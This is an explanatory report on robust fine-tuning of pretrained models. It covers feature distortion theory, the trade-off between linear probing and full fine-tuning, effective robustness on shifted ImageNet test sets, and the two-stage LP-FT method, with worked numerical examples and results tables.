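# Robust fine-tuning methods that preserve pretrained generalization

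## What is robust fine-tuning, and how is generalization measured?

Robust fine-tuning methods adapt a pretrained machine-learning model to a particular task while keeping its ability to handle inputs unlike the task's training data. A pretrained model has already learned from large, broad data, such as several hundred million captioned images or a great deal of text from the web. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as photographs sorted into a thousand categories or sample conversations that show how an assistant should reply. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) describes the aim of robust fine-tuning as preserving generalizability while adding task-specific knowledge. These two goals often conflict. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary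 fine-tuning of image-text models raises accuracy on the target data but severely lowers it elsewhere.

### Features, head, and two ways to fine-tune

In a neural network classifier, all the layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the head, turns the features into a score for each possible answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) writes the classifier as f(x) = vᵀg(x), where g(x) is the list of features for input x and v is the head's list of weights. (With several classes, the head has one such list per class.) Pretraining supplies g. The pretrained model's outputs rarely match the new task's labels, so the new task usually needs a new v.

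Linear probing trains only the head v and freezes the rest of the model, g. Full fine-tuning trains both, which gives it more freedom to fit the new data, and for a long time most practitioners considered it the better choice.

Whether full fine-tuning beats linear probing depends on the test data. In-distribution (ID) test data comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data comes from a different one. Kumar and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. It scored 98% on new CIFAR-10 pictures but 82% on STL, a separate collection of similar subjects. Across ten such pairs of datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. They attribute full fine-tuning's lower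 OOD accuracy to distortion of the pretrained features.

That ranking can reverse. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies over six training domains and found that full fine-tuning scored highest on OOD data (73%) and linear probing lowest (61%). Kumar and colleagues expected such exceptions. In their own tests, full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were poorer or when the ID and OOD data were close together.

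"Robust" has a second meaning in machine learning. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model err, often by pixel changes too small for a person to notice. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) concerns fine-tuning for that purpose. In this report, robust fine-tuning concerns untampered data that differs from the training data, such as photographs from another country, drawings in place of photographs, or the same objects in odd surroundings.

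### How CLIP classifies images without task training

The field took shape around CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of features and one that turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI pretrained it on 400 million image-text pairs. At each step, the networks process a batch of these pairs, and training adjusts them so that an image's features resemble those of its own caption more than those of the other captions in the batch.

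This yields a classifier for almost any set of categories. For each category, the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and runs it through the text network. The resulting lists of features, one per category, form the head. The image network then turns a picture into features, and the model picks the category whose caption features match them best. Researchers call this a zero-shot model because it has been given no labelled examples from the task. Fine-tuning can start from the same head, or the user can train a new one on labelled images.

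### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have built many other test sets around those classes. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) used five of these test sets in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* to compare scores from OpenAI's CLIP experiments with those from their own full fine-tuning run. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

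| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot CLIP | New head trained on ImageNet | Full fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the reference photographs | 76.2 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a later re-collection of the ImageNet test set | 70.1 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 200 classes | 88.9 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | sketches | 60.2 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
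| ObjectNet | objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 70.0 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an older network misclassified, 200 classes | 77.2 | 75.3 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | | 73.3 | 71.8 | 68.6 |

The new head removed more than a third of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, a gain of 9.2 points, and yet the average on the shifted sets fell by 1.5 points. The average hides a split. On ImageNet-V2, which imitates ImageNet closely, accuracy rose by 5.8 points; on the other four sets it fell by between 1.9 and 4.7. Full fine-tuning widened the gap, gaining 10 points on ImageNet and losing almost 12 on ImageNet-A. (The last column comes from a separate copy of the model, whose zero-shot scores were 76.6 on ImageNet and 73.4 on the shifted average, so differences of under a point between columns mean little.)

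### Effective robustness

Raw OOD accuracy is an awkward measure of robustness because a model that improves on ordinary data tends to improve on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for Model A.

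Their remedy is to ask how far a model exceeds expectation. They plotted the standard and shifted accuracy of many models trained on ImageNet alone and found that the points fall close to a single line. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref is the accuracy of model f on the reference test set, Acc_shift is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with reference accuracy x. As an invented example, suppose the line predicts 70% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% reference accuracy, and 82% for a model with 90%. Then A has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points, and B has 76 − 82 = −6 points.

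The line is straight only after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives the fit for ImageNet-V2 as a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896. Zero-shot CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet has a logit of 1.164. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.584, which converts back to a predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 64.2%. CLIP's actual score was 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about +5.9 points. For the version with the new head, the line predicts 75.8% and the actual score was 75.9%, so the advantage has gone even though accuracy on ImageNet-V2 went up.

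Effective robustness can therefore fall when a model improves in every practical respect, and rise when a model gets worse. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. For example, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small changes between neighboring video frames, but those with one standard design (ResNet-50) averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. They lost so much ordinary accuracy that the untreated models still did better on that test.

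### What the early studies found

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness had almost no correlation with resistance to adversarial attack (−0.05) and a weak one with resistance to artificial noise, blur and simulated weather (0.24). Only larger and more diverse training data helped on several shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network pretrained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Given these results, the robustness of zero-shot CLIP was a surprise, and so was how easily further training undid it.

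Andreassen and colleagues then measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. In pretrained models, it rose to a peak partway through training, then fell as training converged, even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had little effective robustness throughout. An image classifier with no text component, evaluated zero-shot by matching its original classes to ImageNet's, had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, so the effect is not specific to training on captions.

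They also examined which images the robust models classified correctly. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison. A pretrained model at its peak robustness classified 10% of these correctly, which suggests that it had learned something different from the standard models, not just slightly more.

None of their attempts to keep the advantage succeeded. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10's shifted test set, so retaining accuracy on the old task did not guarantee robustness on the new one. Wortsman and colleagues had more success later the same year with weight interpolation, which averages the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

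### How far out of distribution are the test sets?

CLIP's advantage depends partly on which reference test is used. The trend line uses ImageNet, which CLIP was not trained on. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, trained CLIP-style models on public image-text collections and predicted OOD accuracy from two reference tests together, one from ImageNet and one from the models' own training source. Models trained on the LAION collection averaged +5.96 points of effective robustness with ImageNet as the only reference, and zero with both references. When the only reference was a test set from YFCC, another image-text collection, ImageNet models appeared more robust.

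CLIP's generalization scores also depend on which images it was trained on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak, 2023) removed images that closely resembled the test sets from LAION, retrained CLIP, and found that its overall performance stayed high. This showed that CLIP had not simply memorized the test images, but millions of other drawings and paintings remained in the training data. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), trained CLIP only on 57 million natural photographs. Its accuracy on cleaned-up sets of sketches, paintings and other renditions was 17.8%, against 39.6% for a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy to 40.8%.

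So a test set can be OOD for the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining, as the sketches and renditions are for CLIP. The loss under fine-tuning is still real, but in these cases the model loses largely knowledge that it gained in pretraining, and less a general ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing whole outputs

Accuracy measures only whether a model's top answer is right. Some methods need a finer measure of how far the model's outputs have moved, usually the KL divergence. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. If a pretrained model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1),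 or about 0.51. Swapping the two models gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

### Why alignment training raises the same problem

Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, using examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its outputs. Developers can cover only a limited range of situations this way, and users will bring others. The training data can also fit more than one rule. A model trained to refuse a few dozen dangerous requests may learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid certain words. OpenAI's CLIP paper makes the same point about images, where many hypotheses are consistent with a handful of examples. But zero-shot CLIP already does what its users want on sketches, so staying close to it is clearly good. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has broad abilities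 worth keeping but does not reliably behave as its developers intend, so alignment training has to change its behavior in every situation while preserving those abilities.

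## Why can full fine-tuning hurt accuracy on unfamiliar inputs?

The leading explanation is the feature distortion theory, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022. They argue that full fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it fits the less-changed features badly. They proved that this happens in a simplified network, then looked for signs of it in real image classifiers.

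### A network simple enough to analyze

In the simplified network both layers are linear, so f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features (with k smaller than d), and the head v combines the features into one output. The true answer has the same form, y = v★ᵀB★x, so a perfect solution exists. B starts at a pretrained matrix B₀ that is close to B★, while the head starts at zero or at random values, as is usual for a new task. Training then reduces the squared error by gradient descent in very small steps.

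For a single training example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2(vᵀBx − y)vxᵀ, so each update adds multiples of training inputs to the rows of B. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and no update changes Bu. This distorts the features, because they change in directions the training data cover and stay fixed in perpendicular directions. Doubling every feature in all directions would do no harm, because the head could halve its weights to compensate.

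The head cannot do all the adjusting while the features stay fixed. The gradient for v depends on B and the gradient for B depends on v, in a way that keeps vvᵀ − BBᵀ at its starting value throughout training. So if the head has to change a lot, the features must change too.

### A worked example

A simple example has two inputs, one feature, and the true function y = x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature, B₀ = (0.707, 0.707), is perfect because multiplying its output by 1.414 gives x₁ + x₂. Every training input lies on the first axis, such as (1, 0), where y = 1.

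Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and trains only the head v. Fitting the training data requires 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414. The resulting function is x₁ + x₂ everywhere, including on the second axis, where there was no training data.

Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and can change v and both entries of B, b₁ and b₂. Because x₂ is zero in all the training data, b₂ has no gradient and stays at 0.707. Both v and b₁ change, but v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, because the training predictions are then all correct. Together, these equations give b₁ = 1.13 and v = 0.88. For the input (0, 1), the model now predicts 0.88 × 0.707 = 0.62 instead of 1.

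Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.88, which raises the prediction for (0, 1) from 0 to 0.62, and the prediction is closest to the true value at the end. A different starting head would have changed the result a lot. Starting from v = 3, the same equations lead to v = 2.94 and b₁ = 0.34, and the prediction overshoots to 2.08. Starting from v = 1.414, the training error is already zero, so the parameters don't change and the model stays correct on all inputs.

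### What the theorem guarantees

The general result, Theorem 3.3 in the paper by Kumar and colleagues, sets a floor under the OOD error of full fine-tuning. The floor holds at every moment of training, not only at the end:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w★‖) / (1 + ‖w★‖)² − ε ]

Here L_ood is the average squared error on OOD data, and ‖w★‖ is the length of the true function's list of weights (w★ = B★ᵀv★). The other quantities carry the theory:

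- φ is the head alignment error, defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv★)² − (v★ᵀv★)²|, where v₀ is the starting head. It is zero when the head starts in the right place, and a larger value raises the floor.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions to which the pretrained features respond and the directions missing from the training data. If the training data fully cover one of the feature directions, cos θ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.
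- ε is the error in the pretrained features. It lowers the floor, because an error left over from pretraining might happen to cancel one that fine-tuning introduces.
- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

In the worked example φ is 2, cos θ is 0.707 and ε is 0. If the OOD inputs have unit variance in both directions, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.24, and the actual error is 0.38. (Formally the theorem needs one more input dimension than the example has. Adding an input that the true function ignores satisfies the condition and changes none of these numbers.)

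The proof shows that full fine-tuning cannot make the model right both along the training directions and outside them. Outside them, the features never change, so the model can be right there only if the head reaches v★. But moving the head that far changes the features along the training directions, which makes the answers there wrong. In the example, moving the head from zero to 1.414 would bring b₁ to 1.58, and the model would answer 2.24 instead of 1 on its own training data.

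As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better ID because it can correct them in the directions that the training data cover. The theory therefore predicts a trade-off in which full fine-tuning is more accurate on familiar inputs and linear probing on unfamiliar ones.

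### The test on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on ten pairs of ID and OOD datasets. For both methods, they chose the training settings by ID accuracy alone. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | ID, full fine-tuning | ID, linear probing | OOD, full fine-tuning | OOD, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
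| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close re-collection | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30, 30 broad categories such as "fruit" | other kinds within each category | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17, 17 animal groups | other species, e.g. polar bears after black bears | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art and paintings | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
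| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, closely imitate their in-distribution datasets, so they don't meet the theory's condition that the shift be large. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. Its average lead on the other seven sets was only about 1.2 points.

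All three large gaps came from CLIP models, while the CIFAR-10, Entity-30, Living-17 and satellite models had other pretraining. To test the effect of the starting model, the team repeated the Living-17 test with CLIP networks. With a CLIP ResNet-50, both methods scored 94.7% ID, but linear probing scored 78.6% OOD and full fine-tuning 67.3%. This 11-point gap is more than twice the one in the table, although linear probing did worse with this network than with the original one. Feature quality, at least as measured by probing accuracy, does not by itself determine the size of the gap.

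They also tested whether full fine-tuning did worse only because it ran for too long. They used the OOD test data, which a real developer would not have, to choose each method's settings and the stopping point for full fine-tuning. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. The ranking of the two methods reversed only on the satellite images. This fits the finding by Andreassen and colleagues that OOD accuracy was still rising when effective robustness peaked.

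### Did the features move as predicted?

Accuracy alone cannot confirm the mechanism, so Kumar and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance each image's features moved during full fine-tuning. On average, ID features moved further than OOD features on Living-17 (0.0188 against 0.0167), Entity-30 (0.0305 against 0.0260) and DomainNet (2.08 against 1.60). On the satellite images, OOD features moved further (0.0562 against 0.0487).

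The differences are mostly in the predicted direction, but they are modest. In the linear model, features in unseen directions do not move at all, whereas on Living-17 the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. Some shared movement is expected, since a photograph of a polar bear has much in common with one of a black bear. But the measurement cannot show that a 13% difference in movement caused a loss of more than four points in accuracy.

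Feature distances are also an imperfect measure of the damage from fine-tuning. If training rotated all the features and rotated the head to match, the features would move without changing any output. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which rotating a network's internal activations preserves the distance between every pair of inputs but can change what the later layers compute.

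Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured feature change with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar the inputs' features are to one another before and after training, and a score of 1 means this pattern has not changed. Full fine-tuning scored 0.78 on Living-17 and 0.61 on DomainNet, and its OOD accuracy was lower than linear probing's by 10 and 35 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10 the features also changed a lot, with a score of 0.68, but full fine-tuning was more accurate on both shifted sets, at 89.6% and 85.5% against 81.9% for linear probing on each. One of those sets was STL, where Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse with the same kind of network and pretraining. Large feature changes therefore do not necessarily reduce OOD accuracy, and details of the training run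 can determine which method does better.

### When full fine-tuning comes out ahead

The theory predicts that full fine-tuning can beat linear probing when the pretrained features are poor. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Living-17 with a version of their pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Both methods got worse, but full fine-tuning overtook linear probing, with 71% OOD accuracy against 66%.

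The same condition may explain the reversed ranking in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. Both studies used DomainNet, but the later one started from a network pretrained on 14 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the earlier one started from CLIP, whose pretraining data included many drawings and paintings. Kumar and colleagues had warned that ImageNet pretraining alone does not give good features for DomainNet. The studies also trained on different domains, so the starting model may not explain the whole reversal.

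Results are also mixed outside image classification. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared the two methods on models of electrical brain signals and found that full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. The outcome depended largely on the starting model. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, and fell from 53.6% to 34.0% on one dataset. CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25 conditions, by 5.9 points on average. For a model that answers questions about images, *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning improved accuracy on ID data and on both near and far OOD data.

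These exceptions expose a weakness in how researchers apply the theory. The EEG study attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion and CBraMod's gains to a pretraining method that tolerates fine-tuning. That may well be right, but the study only compared accuracies and didn't test a remedy for distortion. The theorem defines feature quality as a quantity, ε, but in practice nobody knows the ideal features needed to calculate it. If researchers call features good whenever linear probing beats full fine-tuning, no result can refute the theory. A convincing test has to measure feature quality before comparing the two methods, as the experiment with the weaker network did.

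### A taste for simple cues

Trivedi and colleagues propose a second cause, simplicity bias, which can occur alongside distortion. Neural networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as a texture or a background, over complex ones, such as the shape of an animal, even when the complex cue is more reliable.

To isolate it, they built "dominoes", images that pair a CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit. The picture determines the correct label, but in training the digit matched the picture's class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time (a 2 with a bird, for example). A model could therefore score well using only the digit. For the OOD test, they used STL pictures and paired them with digits at random.

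| Accuracy with random digits (%) | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Same network trained from random weights | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

When the digits matched the STL pictures, full fine-tuning scored 98% to 99% and linear probing 92% to 95%. So full fine-tuning had learned to rely on the digit, and relied on it much more as it became a better predictor. Pretraining gave some protection, since the network trained from random weights did little better than chance.

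This failure differs somewhat from the one in the theorem, where the damage occurs in directions that the training data lack. Here, every training image contained the picture that determines the label, and the pretrained features were good enough to classify it, but full fine-tuning reached the same training accuracy in an easier way. In both cases, many solutions fit the training data equally well, and full fine-tuning tends to reach one that makes poor use of what the model learned in pretraining.

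### Is the head to blame?

A model can also fail on OOD data with its features intact, if the head combines them badly. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) examined this possibility by keeping a network's features and refitting only a linear head on data from the test domain, which is normally unavailable for training. The results led to the conjecture that features from ordinary training may already be good enough for OOD generalization in many applications, which would make the head the weak point.

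In the worked example, B is (1.13, 0.707) after full fine-tuning, and no single multiplier turns that into (1, 1). Refitting the head on data that vary equally in both directions therefore lowers the root-mean-square error only from 0.38 to 0.32. Refitting cannot remove the remaining error, which comes from distorted features. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, though, and they may retain enough information for a new head to recover most of what was lost.

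CLIP's losses on the five shifted ImageNet sets suggest that both the new head and the changes to the features contribute. Training only a new head lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while the full fine-tuning run by Wortsman and colleagues lowered it by about five. Kumar and colleagues point out that this run began from the zero-shot head instead of a random one, so it should have avoided much of the head alignment error. It would not have avoided all of it, since retraining the head raised ImageNet accuracy by nine points. A badly placed starting head therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's losses.

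### Beyond linear networks

The theorem covers two linear layers, squared error and idealized gradient descent, and practical training departs from all three. For instance, the popular optimizer AdamW rescales the step for each parameter separately, which breaks the exact link between the head and the features. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that, on datasets with distribution shift, AdamW beat plain stochastic gradient descent, often by large margins on two modern network designs and by less on older ones. The theorem does not explain these differences between optimizers.

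Later work nevertheless supports the importance of the starting head. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, found that the training accuracy and loss at the start of fine-tuning determine the "energy" available to change the features, and that more energy moves the features further from the original ones. This generalizes the worked example, in which a head of 1.414 left no error, so nothing moved. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the scale of the weights, both during pretraining and when part of the network is reinitialized, also affects how well the fine-tuned model generalizes.

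*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) is the closest extension of the proof's setting to nonlinear networks. Most modern networks contain a nonlinearity like the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. In the paper's simulation, the correct function is a sum of 21 ReLU units. The "pretrained" network already has 20 of them right and must learn the last from 4,000 examples, far fewer than its 10,500 hidden weights. To measure distortion, Boursier and Flammarion refitted the output weights on the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error, so that a badly placed head would not be counted as damage to the features.

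Full fine-tuning distorted the features from the start and generalized poorly, even though it reached almost zero training error. Linear probing caused no distortion but could not learn the missing unit, so its test error stayed above a fixed level. The best results came from methods that restrained the hidden weights, including one that let the output weights learn much faster. Similarly, in the worked example, the prediction for (0, 1) ends at 0.87 instead of 0.62 if the head learns ten times faster than the features. Boursier and Flammarion found that training the head first only delayed the distortion in their setting. Their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so distortion can also reduce ordinary test accuracy when training data are scarce.

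### A different pattern in language models

Fine-tuning a language model usually keeps the pretrained output layer, because the task is still to predict the next word, so the large head error that the theorem relies on is absent. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this case with an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several interchangeable sequences. They pretrained small language models on the whole grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions.

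The deleted expansions soon fell from about half of the models' output to nearly zero. Internally, the models still represented deleted and retained expansions as equivalent, and they could use a deleted expansion earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training, as random noise in the updates slowly shifted the parameters. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the behavior disappears and quadruples the time until the internal representations degrade. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap between losing the behavior and losing the representations.

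The behavior thus disappeared while the features that supported it were still intact, which is nearly the opposite of feature distortion. The two findings are compatible because the theorem predicts little distortion when the head starts in the right place. But the two problems need different remedies, since a small adjustment may be enough to restore a suppressed behavior, while a feature overwritten in training has to be learned again.

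*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports another difference, found across 18 language models and 17 tasks. Full fine-tuning moved the internal representations of all inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the shared direction (1 would mean identical directions). A shift common to all inputs preserves the differences between them, unlike the selective change in the linear model. Testing whether inputs far from the fine-tuning tasks move in the same way would show if the distortion theory applies to these models.

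## Does training the output layer first prevent the damage?

If a poorly initialized head causes the distortion, training the head before the other layers change should prevent much of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this in 2022 with LP-FT, which applies linear probing and then fine-tuning. On average, it outperformed either method alone, although its advantage shrinks when the model already has a good head.

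### The procedure

The developer first freezes the pretrained network and fits only a head to its features, usually by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This stage takes little compute because it never updates the network. The developer then unfreezes the network and trains it together with the fitted head, at a lower learning rate than in full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage five passes through the data, to match the ten used for full fine-tuning. Practitioners already knew the recipe as a rule of thumb, but nobody had used it to protect OOD accuracy.

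### Why a trained head leaves the features alone

Proposition 3.7 in the paper by Kumar and colleagues generalizes the case in the worked example where the head started in the right place and nothing moved. It assumes perfect pretrained features, meaning B₀ = UB★ for some rotation U. It also assumes that the training data neither fully cover nor entirely miss any of the feature directions. Then, at every moment t of full fine-tuning:

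- L_ood(t) > 0 if the head starts at random values
- L_ood(t) = 0 if the head starts at the linear probing solution

With perfect features, linear probing finds the head v = Uv★, which predicts every training output correctly. The fine-tuning gradients are 2BXᵀr for the head and 2vrᵀX for the features B, where X holds the training inputs and r the training errors. Since r is zero, both gradients are zero, and fine-tuning changes neither the head nor the features.

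The proposition is limited because linear probing alone already has zero OOD error when the features are perfect, so the second stage cannot reduce it. For imperfect features, the paper gives a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning but no upper bound on the error of LP-FT.

A third input shows what can happen in the imperfect case. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the pretrained feature is B₀ = (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), and the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The correct answer is 1 for all three inputs below.

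| Method | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1), absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Full fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| LP-FT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Linear probing cannot fit both training inputs with one multiplier. LP-FT then adjusts the features to correct the small remaining errors, and the head barely changes (from 1.803 to 1.804). The prediction in the unseen direction therefore stays close to its value after linear probing.

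### Results on the ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on the same ten pairs of datasets they had used to compare full fine-tuning with linear probing. It averaged 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD. The OOD average was 9.6 points higher than full fine-tuning's and 2.7 points higher than linear probing's.

| Shifted test data | LP-FT accuracy (%) | Gain over full fine-tuning | Gain over linear probing |
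|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 90.7 | +8.3 | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 93.5 | +1.2 | +10.8 |
| Entity-30 | 62.3 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Living-17 | 82.6 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| DomainNet | 80.7 | +25.2 | +1.0 |
| Satellite images | 36.8 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| Mean of the four ImageNet shifts | about 60.5 | about +12.5 | about +2.4 |

LP-FT was best or tied for best on all ten test sets, counting Entity-30 as a tie because the deficit there is within the margin of error. Its largest gains over linear probing came on the two test sets for CIFAR-10. On the next four rows the two methods differ by a point or less, so LP-FT's main benefit there is reaching linear probing's OOD accuracy without giving up ID accuracy.

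The exception was the satellite images, where LP-FT scored 51.8% ID and full fine-tuning scored 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for that task. If so, LP-FT did worse because it barely changes the features, and these needed to change.

LP-FT also does not always match linear probing on out-of-distribution data. On Living-17 with a CLIP ResNet-50, it scored 77.0%, 1.6 points below linear probing. With a larger CLIP network, LP-FT scored 86.1%, linear probing 87.6% and full fine-tuning 81.5%.

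The features moved much less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning, consistent with the theory. On Living-17, they moved about 20 times less. The ratio for ID inputs was about 9 on the satellite images, 30 on CIFAR-10, 100 on Entity-30 and over 1,000 on DomainNet.

The dominoes test, in which a handwritten digit can serve as an easy shortcut to the label, gave similar results. Trivedi and colleagues found that when the digit matched the label in 95% of training examples, LP-FT scored 84.2% on tests with random digits, higher than both linear probing and full fine-tuning. When the digit matched the label in every training example, LP-FT scored 75.5%, slightly below linear probing but far above full fine-tuning.

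### The second stage has to be gentle

Besides starting from a trained head, LP-FT uses a smaller learning rate than full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues searched for the second-stage rate in a range ten times lower than the one for full fine-tuning. They chose the rates by ID accuracy, so the comparison is a fair test of the two recipes, but the reduced feature movement cannot all be attributed to the head.

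Trivedi and colleagues found that to do well on Living-17 and DomainNet, LP-FT needed very small learning rates and frozen batch-normalization parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. The resulting models were close to linear probes, with CKA similarities to the pretrained model of 0.99 and 0.92. CIFAR-10 required more change, and full fine-tuning was more accurate there in-distribution (95.4% against 94.4%) and on one of the two shifted test sets.

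Using a higher learning rate for the head than for the other layers can also protect the features. On Living-17, making the head's rate ten times higher raised the OOD accuracy of full fine-tuning from 77.7% to 80.4%, about half of LP-FT's gain.

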